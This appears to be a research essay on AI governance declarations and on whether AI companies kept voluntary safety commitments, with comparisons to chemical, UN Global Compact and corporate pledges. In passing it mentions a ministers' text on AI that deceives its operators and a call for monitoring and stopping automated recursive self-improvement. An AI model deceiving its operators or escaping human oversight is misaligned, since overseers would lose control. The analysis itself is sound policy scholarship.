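The United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris, but they gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on AI governance and did not sufficiently address national security, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. The prime minister's office said only that Britain had not been able to agree on every part of the text (The Wire).

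Britain's explanation looks weaker because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer about governance and no stronger on national security. Something besides the wording probably influenced its 2025 decision. A wish to stay close to Washington would fit both decisions, but so would a loss of interest in arguing over summit texts.

The wording of the summit declarations changed more between Paris and New Delhi than the US government's position did. The Trump administration was in office for both summits and still opposed global governance of AI at the second. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to New Delhi, called there for firmly rejecting it, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Paris participants had reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance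 and a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN. It promises respect for "national sovereignty" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that MeriTalk connects to positions the administration had already taken.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the endorsement might reveal some American openness to voluntary cooperation. The administration could also have signed because the text required nothing of it. Iran, Russia and Cuba signed the same text, which is hard to explain if it required much.

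### Did more members make the texts weaker?

The number of signatories explains less of the loss of content than it appears to from the table. Counting the EU as one party, Bletchley had 29 endorsers and New Delhi has 92, and the content thinned as the numbers grew. This seems to confirm the law of the least ambitious program, as in the five-party example, where admitting a party with a low ceiling weakens the text for everyone.

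Agreement was already difficult at Bletchley, where the group included the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, but it still agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Of the 28 original countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi declaration. If newcomers had been holding them back, those 26 countries could have published a stronger statement among themselves. There was a precedent for working in a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU met separately at Bletchley with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss safety testing.

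The same eleven parties signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which names no specific danger. The next day, 28 parties, including those eleven, agreed on a ministers' text in which they described AI that deceives its operators and set themselves the task on thresholds. The larger group produced the stronger text, so adding parties need not weaken one. The comparison is imperfect because leaders often leave details to their ministers. China's absence from the ministers' list could also have made agreement easier.

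Paris also fits the theory poorly. If the United States was the party least willing to accept language on safety, its refusal should have freed the others to go further, yet they published a text with no mention of catastrophic harm. They may have had too little time to rewrite a text meant to attract a reluctant government. The Council of the EU's draft was circulating as the version for adoption three days before the summit opened.

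The rival explanation is that governments' priorities changed. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden between the Seoul and Paris summits, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". France and India, the next two hosts after Seoul, chose "action" and "impact" as their summits' themes. Brookings describes the New Delhi summit as the high point of a shift from safety towards spreading the technology. Many governments worry more about being left without AI than about its dangers, and the summit's official programme reflected that.

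Small groups moved the same way. At the G7 summit in June 2026, seven rich democracies made commitments on child safety, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's own scheme for getting AI developers to report on their safety practices. Seven governments are few enough to agree on a lot if they want to. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

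The two explanations overlap, because new members bring their own priorities. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026, and governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A wider summit therefore has more members who want computing power and training. But a government that wants computing power has no obvious reason to delete a sentence about biological weapons. Changed priorities, above all in Washington, seem to explain most of the lost safety content, and wider membership much of what replaced it. Neither explains well the lack of prohibitions, which was the same with 11 endorsers as with 92.

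### Texts whose signatories would not have to obey

Two 2026 declarations contain the kind of sentence that the summits never produced. Most of their signatories do not build frontier AI or command nuclear weapons, so they were free to ask for a great deal.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles. One would ban work on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and control it. Others would require safety tests before any chatbot goes on sale and "criminal penalties for executives" responsible for catastrophic harm. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Their coalition wrote the text in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on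 the dangers of AI. Conservatives, progressives, unions and churches disagree about far more than the eleven parties in Seoul did, yet they agreed on a ban. Apparently, negotiators soften a text more because they expect to have to comply with it than because their philosophies differ.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* "agree with the spirit of the following principles", which does not commit them to following those principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also supported the "spirit" of the principles but wrote a supplement to protect workers, including a call for stronger bargaining rights. Mustafa Suleyman is the most notable signatory because, as an AI executive at Microsoft, he has some power over what a large developer builds. If Microsoft developed superintelligence before the declaration's conditions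 were met, a critic could quote his signature to him, but he could reply that he had endorsed the spirit of a law that had not yet been enacted.

The Nobel assembly's Rome Declaration, which followed from Pope Leo's encyclical, is closer to an arms control proposal. More than 30 Nobel laureates took part in the closing event, according to *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* (Taboada and Torres Fonseca, 2026). The full text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), includes the clear rule that the decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should never be made by an automated system". The participants also opposed any organisation beginning, or any government allowing, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI without people, unless someone can monitor the process and stop it. They added that developers should publish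 the principles that guide their models and be legally liable if the models depart from them.

The participants call for a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear command, so each nuclear power can claim that its own integration is careful. They want nuclear weapons eliminated within a "time-bound framework" but suggest no date. Even a deadline would mean little, because the signatories could not meet it by their own efforts.

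The declaration's stronger wording comes with less practical force. Laureates can keep every promise in it without altering any weapon or model, and governments can ignore it without breaking any promise of their own. Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended the assembly, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), but their presence did not commit their employers. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

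Less than two weeks later, on 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders published their own appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They shared the laureates' worry that automating AI research could make progress too fast to understand or control. But they did not promise to stop, although they were the people who could have. They asked the US government only to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace. Clarke calls the request vague. It may also reflect a real gap, since the laureates' condition depends on tools for monitoring and stopping the process, and somebody has to build them.

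## How far AI companies have kept joint promises

AI companies have also made joint promises about their own conduct. Outside researchers have checked whether companies kept three sets of them: eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, an accord on elections signed in Munich in February 2024, and safety commitments made at the Seoul summit that May. These texts are a better test than most of whether signing changes behavior, because the signatories themselves would have to act differently.

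### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

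The three-page document assigned nobody to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on what each had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

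The average score was 53.3 percent, according to the results in the version published in the proceedings of the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. (Its abstract gives 54 percent, and other versions give 52.) OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3 percent). Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all scored above 70 percent, but nine of the 16 companies scored 50 percent or less.

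The averages for each commitment below come from Wang and colleagues' longer version, in which a few scores differ slightly.

| Commitment | What the companies promised, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts probe new models for dangers | 35% |
| Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 50% |
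| Model weights | Protect the files that make up a model from theft and leaks | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Advance safety research and privacy, protect children, empower safety teams | 55% |
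| Society's greatest challenges | Support useful research, training and public understanding of AI | 35% |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company met the researchers' standard for programmes that help citizens understand AI.

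### From a sentence to a score

The commitment on model weights shows how the researchers turned a promise into a percentage. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission. In its text, the White House asked companies to limit access to "those whose job function requires it", establish "a robust insider threat detection program" and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

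Wang and colleagues made each of these an indicator with a stricter test. Controls had to protect the weights in particular, so general good practice in cloud security did not count, and neither did restricting access to code or training data.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
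| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| The other 11 | No | No | No | 0% |

The companies earned eight points out of a possible 48, which is 17 percent. (The published version also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but this cannot be right. If 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, the average cannot exceed 20.8 percent.)

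OpenAI earned its points for building secure research environments and for AccessManager, a service that controls which staff can reach sensitive resources, including weights. It missed the third because the researchers found no evidence of an insider threat programme. They cited an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", which suggests that the company was at least building one, but they counted only companies' own disclosures. Anthropic may well restrict access to its weights, but it missed a point because its policy describes tools for managing access without saying that they apply to weights.

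### What the scores miss

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company with a zero may still guard its weights well. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that describes its defences in detail can help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more.

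The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some promises did not apply to every company, and the scoring handled this inconsistently. Companies whose models produce no audio or images received full marks for watermarking. Without those four points, Nvidia, one of these companies, would have scored 42 percent instead of 50. But companies that mostly do not develop models still scored zero for protecting weights. So did Stability AI, which releases model weights openly, although the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. Watermarking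 would probably still rank first, since the eight companies that do make audio or images averaged 84 percent, but the gap between 92 percent for watermarking and 17 percent for protecting weights exaggerates the difference in how companies treated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, nevertheless cites a study in which companies showed "the highest commitment" to content provenance and the lowest to the security of weights.

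Wang and colleagues may have scored some models that the promise did not cover. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. They assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that arguably does not meet that threshold.

The study is better suited to ranking companies by openness than to measuring the effect of signing, because it includes no companies that refused to sign and no scores from before July 2023. The automated part of the search covered company actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures. Some documents in the longer version's references are even older, including Scale AI's acceptable use policy from 2022. Any points for such documents reward conduct that came before the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show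 whether they changed anything "relative to what they may have done absent making such commitments".

In the study, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

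Inflection signed with the first group but scored 36.7 percent, much like the later signatories. The other six early signatories averaged 74.4 percent. They are mostly large developers of advanced models, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on such commitments. Membership itself earned points for information sharing. These six companies would probably have scored higher even if everyone had signed on the same day.

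### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, technology companies at the Munich Security Conference promised to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The accord's eight commitments include detecting and labelling deceptive content, sharing detection tools and educating voters. They apply only where they are "relevant for services each company provides" (Munich Security Conference, *The launch of the AI Elections Accord*).

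A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed how the 27 signatories had done. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, looked at three occasions when companies could report their progress. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, 85 percent provided some information. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website that September, and 12 answered the Brennan Center's own request in December. Companies had little time to answer that last request. The center's email to Amazon, dated 18 December, asked for a statement before 16 January. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research responded all three times. The signatories had committed to being transparent with the public, but on average their reports covered about two-thirds of the commitments.

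The Brennan Center rated the companies on their own claims without checking whether they were true. Its methodology appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows how much a rating could depend on how a company described its work. In its update for the website, Google said that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the center rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its letter to Warner, Google listed information panels, a €25 million investment and support for a fact-checking fund, and the rating for the same commitment rose to fully met. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, so those ratings reflect missing reports at least as much as a failure to act.

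Even a perfect report would leave the accord's effect unclear. The Brennan Center pointed out in its first criticism of the accord that about half of the signatories had already made the same or similar promises to the White House the summer before. A company that watermarked its images in 2024 could have been keeping either promise, or following a plan older than both. The center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election, but this is weak evidence that the accord worked, since nobody knows how much disinformation the companies stopped.

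### The Seoul deadline

The promise companies made in Seoul is easier to check because part of it had a deadline. Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists four more that have joined since. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Details of the thresholds were due before the Paris summit of February 2025.

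Twelve of the 20 signatories have published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI. The 12 are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The paper lists six signatories that have not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It puts the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. At most 11 companies can have met the deadline with a finished text, because xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released the final version in August.

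The timing suggests that the commitment had some effect. More than half of the frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted came out in 2025, the year of the deadline. The promise cannot explain Anthropic's first policy, which was published in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have not published frameworks. This comparison group is very small, and companies that already planned to publish had more reason to sign. Still, of the three cases, this one comes closest to showing that a promise changed what companies did, though the change was limited to writing documents.

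### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the companies never agreed to meet them, so the scores don't measure how many promises the companies kept. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54 percent, so the frameworks could be much better.

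The results on thresholds relate more directly to what companies agreed to in Seoul. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks tend to describe intolerable risks with words like "severe" without explaining what counts as severe. They often qualify important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so a company that goes ahead with a dangerous model could argue that it considered stopping. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also found the thresholds vague and gave no company a grade above B-minus.

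Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Checks on those decisions are much weaker. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors' models. If one company releases a dangerous model, the others can treat a similar release as adding little risk, and all of them can relax their standards without breaking a promise.

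On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and scored 90 percent for external audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which may partly explain why G42 did well on SaferAI's criteria. They also suggest that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, so ambitious promises are easier for them to make.

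### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can comply with its framework by changing it first. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outside teams test its safeguards. The final version in August omitted both. It also changed a statement that xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations to "we may notify". Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI had committed to share evaluation results, but it released the model without the usual document reporting them. xAI did not explain the changes to the framework. A draft is a weak promise, and the sequence does not prove that xAI changed the text to fit the model.

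In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, which meant stopping work on a model it could not make safe enough, even if competitors carried on. Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a better way to revise a framework, since outsiders can judge the argument. The change is still a retreat on a point the Seoul commitments cover. In Freshfields' summary, the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above the thresholds does not depend on what competitors do.

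The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits but recommended reversing a change in version 3 of the company's framework. It concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute is a campaign group and not a neutral judge, but SaferAI had found the same gaps.

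Upcoming laws make it harder to credit recent improvements to the voluntary promise. If a company wrote a vague framework for the Seoul summit and a detailed one for a regulator, the regulator probably prompted the added detail.

Frequent revision also makes compliance hard to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether the company kept its word has to establish which version applied when it made a particular decision.

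### Whether precise promises did better

The White House scores show no clear link between how precise a commitment is and how well companies kept it. Precise commitments might be easier to keep, because staff know what to do, or harder, because there are fewer excuses. Companies averaged 55 percent on the vaguest of the eight commitments, which covers societal risks and includes the aims of "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". They scored lower on two more precise commitments, rewarding people who report weaknesses and protecting model weights, but higher on watermarking, which is also fairly precise.

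This comparison is not a fair test of whether clearer wording leads to more disclosure, because the two promises cover such different subjects. A company gains good publicity from a partnership on child safety, but it may have good reasons not to disclose how it stores its model weights. The two promises would probably have led to different amounts of disclosure even if their wording had been equally clear.

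The results also depend on how strictly reviewers scored the companies. Where the White House's wording was vague, Wang and colleagues had to write their own test. For the vague phrase "empowering trust and safety teams", they required evidence of a named team with enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection passed. Microsoft, which had a responsible AI council, would have passed a looser test, and perhaps several others would have too. In the election review, the Brennan Center judged companies more strictly where the accord's language was binding than where it was tentative, as in "this might include". The same amount of work could therefore receive a lower rating under a firmer promise.

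The Seoul commitments offer a slightly better comparison because the same companies accepted both a precise task and a vaguer one. Twelve of the 20 published a framework, as the precise task required, though some did so late. None of those 12 did well on the vaguer task, which was to state how much risk is too much in terms that outsiders could verify. This is what one would expect if precision helps, but publishing a document is also much easier than deciding how many deaths would be intolerable.

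A proper test would give similar companies the same task, worded precisely for some and vaguely for others, and send someone inside to see what they did. Without that, comparisons will tend to miss precise promises that companies abandoned. For example, the frameworks in force in late 2026 do not include xAI's original thresholds or Anthropic's promise to pause, so someone who read only those frameworks would not know that either had been dropped.

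## What signing changed in business, chemicals and human rights

Studies that scored AI companies had few or no non-signatories to compare them with. Chemical manufacturers, large corporations and governments have been signing statements of principle for decades, and enough of their peers did not sign to form comparison groups. Some studies of these groups also use records that the signatories did not write, such as regulators' records of fines.

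### Signatories are different to begin with

Selection bias makes a declaration look more effective than it is when the companies that sign it already follow it. It can also make a declaration look less effective, because a company with a poor reputation may sign to improve its image. In a simple comparison with non-signatories, faults the company had before signing would then look like effects of the declaration.

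Suppose that chemical plants in a voluntary programme each released 120 tonnes of pollution a year before joining and 100 tonnes a few years later, while plants outside it went from 80 tonnes to 50. Members cut 20 tonnes and non-members cut 30. If members would also have cut 30 tonnes without joining, the programme caused each member to release 10 tonnes a year more. Comparing only the final levels would overstate the harm, because 40 tonnes of the 50-tonne gap existed before members joined. Looking only at members would make the programme seem helpful, because their pollution fell.

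Economists call this last calculation difference-in-differences. It fails if signatories' conduct was already changing differently from outsiders' before they signed, so researchers often add other methods. They may match each signatory with outsiders of similar size and profits. Or they may look for an "instrument", something that makes companies more likely to sign but does not otherwise affect their conduct, and use only the differences in signing that it explains. Neither method can rule out every hidden difference.

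### A pledge by chemical manufacturers

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole American chemical industry fell. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

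King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, write that the codes prescribed activities and left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

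King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US government. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to be members.

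Members then improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test had little data, because it could use only companies that joined or left after 1990, and most members belonged throughout. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

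The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. If so, it mostly affected companies that had not signed. Lenox later told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry's progress came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

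Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as their instrument, reasoning that it leads companies to join but does not itself prevent accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. Matching similar plants gave a much smaller figure of 0.66 per 100. The instrument is open to doubt because regulatory pressure might also lead companies to tighten their safety procedures. But both methods suggest a benefit, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

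Companies have a stronger self-interest in preventing explosions than in reducing routine emissions, because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant and hurt competitors too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to other chemical companies after a major crisis in the industry, and less once Responsible Care existed. Members therefore had good reason to share what they knew about safety.

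### What outside certification added

The association announced an overhaul in 2002. From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors, with all first audits due by the end of 2007. This was close to the reform King and Lenox had hoped for. Researchers could then run a second test by comparing members before and after certification with companies that never needed it.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither result proves the effect was zero, and most members had been under the certification system for only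 a few years when the data ended.

The auditors' instructions probably explain much of this. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), certification required a company to have a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress towards them, but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant could pass if it kept good records. The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its audits. The two most systematic studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than others, while another found no link between certification and lower emissions.

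Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. The sociologist Joseph Rees concluded from interviews and observation, not a statistical comparison, that the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute this partly to the government regulator that backed the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, which competed little with each other, so the same arrangement might not work for 1,500 chemical firms.

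### Joining the UN Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in 2000 to get companies to follow principles on human rights, labour and the environment, and added a principle against corruption in 2004. A chief executive joins by sending a letter of support. The company must then publish an annual progress report, which the Compact does not verify. Its founders meant the Compact to work through discussion and shared examples of good practice. Georg Kell, who ran it, said they had kept the entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn.

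Early studies disagreed about whether membership made a difference. A study of the world's 2,000 largest companies found that members were more likely to have human rights policies, and another, of large carmakers and utilities, found that members were more likely to publish sustainability reports to a recognised standard. A third found that membership had no effect on how the top 100 companies on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange checked their operations for human rights problems. Berliner and Prakash (2014) object in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* that none of these studies dealt with selection, since companies that tend to write policies anyway may be more likely to join.

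Berliner and Prakash tracked 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using an investment research firm's ratings of their environmental and human rights records. The ratings list "strengths", such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses in the supply chain. They treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths and 0.5 more concerns than other companies did over the same years. Members therefore made more of the cheap improvements, while their more serious problems grew relative to those of other companies. The increase in concerns appeared in every version of the analysis, including one that matched each member with five similar non-members.

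Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, so a few bad cases could strongly affect the results. Members also had more concerns than other companies before they joined. A company that expected a scandal might have joined for protection, and membership would then precede the bad ratings without causing them. Berliner and Prakash's instruments, which measure how many other companies in the same sector had joined, do not fully remove this problem, because a controversy over mining or clothing factories can affect a whole sector. The study is stronger evidence that joining failed to fix serious problems than that it made them worse.

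The UN Global Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014 for failing to submit their reports, according to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants*. A company that filed on time would have remained a member even if it had polluted a river.

### The Business Roundtable's new purpose

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of large American employers. Since 1997 the Roundtable had held that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders. The signatories promised to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

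The legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, found that almost none of the chief executives had sought their board's approval to sign, though a company that intended to change its purpose would normally consult its board. They then collected more than 600 bylaws, governance guidelines and other documents from 128 of the signatory companies (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022). They concluded that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021). This is good evidence about what the executives thought they were signing, but weaker evidence about conduct, since a company can treat its workers better without amending its bylaws.

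*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the conduct of 141 signatories with that of 3,961 other listed companies, weighted so that the two groups were similar in size, profitability, growth, debt and several other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a recorded violation of federal law in 2018 or 2020. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. The gap did not narrow after they signed.

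Most of the period studied after signing fell in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted almost every business, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found the same result when they added 2017 and 2021. Fines also depend on where inspectors go, and inspectors may visit famous companies more often. This could inflate the gap between signatories and other companies, but it would not explain why signatories failed to improve. The 40 companies in the study that signed later, after seeing how the public reacted, had records no worse than those of non-signatories.

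Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They found that signatories already had higher commercial ratings for social and environmental performance than other companies in 2019, and that their ratings for the treatment of employees and communities then improved. Signatories were also slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

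Both studies can be right about their own data. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that ratings firms ranked signatories above similar companies, but their earlier research suggests that such ratings follow how much a company discloses and have little to do with its violations or emissions. Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss because it is expensive. Dammann and Lawrence do not argue that the statement created new duties, though. They think investors could learn from it which executives already cared about the issues it covered. A signature can be informative in this way without having any effect, since the same executives might have left Russia anyway.

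### Experiments on individuals

A declaration might still influence the people who read it, even if it doesn't change the organisation. Experimenters can test this without selection bias by choosing at random who sees the text.

In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, changes decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in eleven short scenarios, and told only some of them to consider the code. The instruction made no detectable difference to the answers. The sample was too small to exclude a slight effect, and the scenarios were hypothetical, so no participant risked a job or a bonus. On the other hand, the experiment made an effect more likely than it would be at work, where few developers have the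 code in front of them when they make a decision.

A 2018 replication did not confirm an earlier finding that a moral text could make people more honest. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that, when given the chance to cheat on a test they marked themselves, people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than people who recalled ten books they had read at school. Verschuere and many colleagues repeated the experiment at 25 laboratories. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories and 4,674 people, those who recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more problems, a difference small enough to be chance.

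Both experiments are evidence that reading good principles is not enough by itself. But nobody signed anything in either one, and colleagues and customers had no opportunity to complain, so the experiments do not test what happens when someone else can hold a person to those principles.

### Where human rights treaties helped

Human rights treaties legally bind governments, unlike the declarations of companies and churches, but most governments that break them face no court that can make them stop. Research on these treaties is therefore relevant to non-binding declarations too, though judges and campaigners can do more with a treaty.

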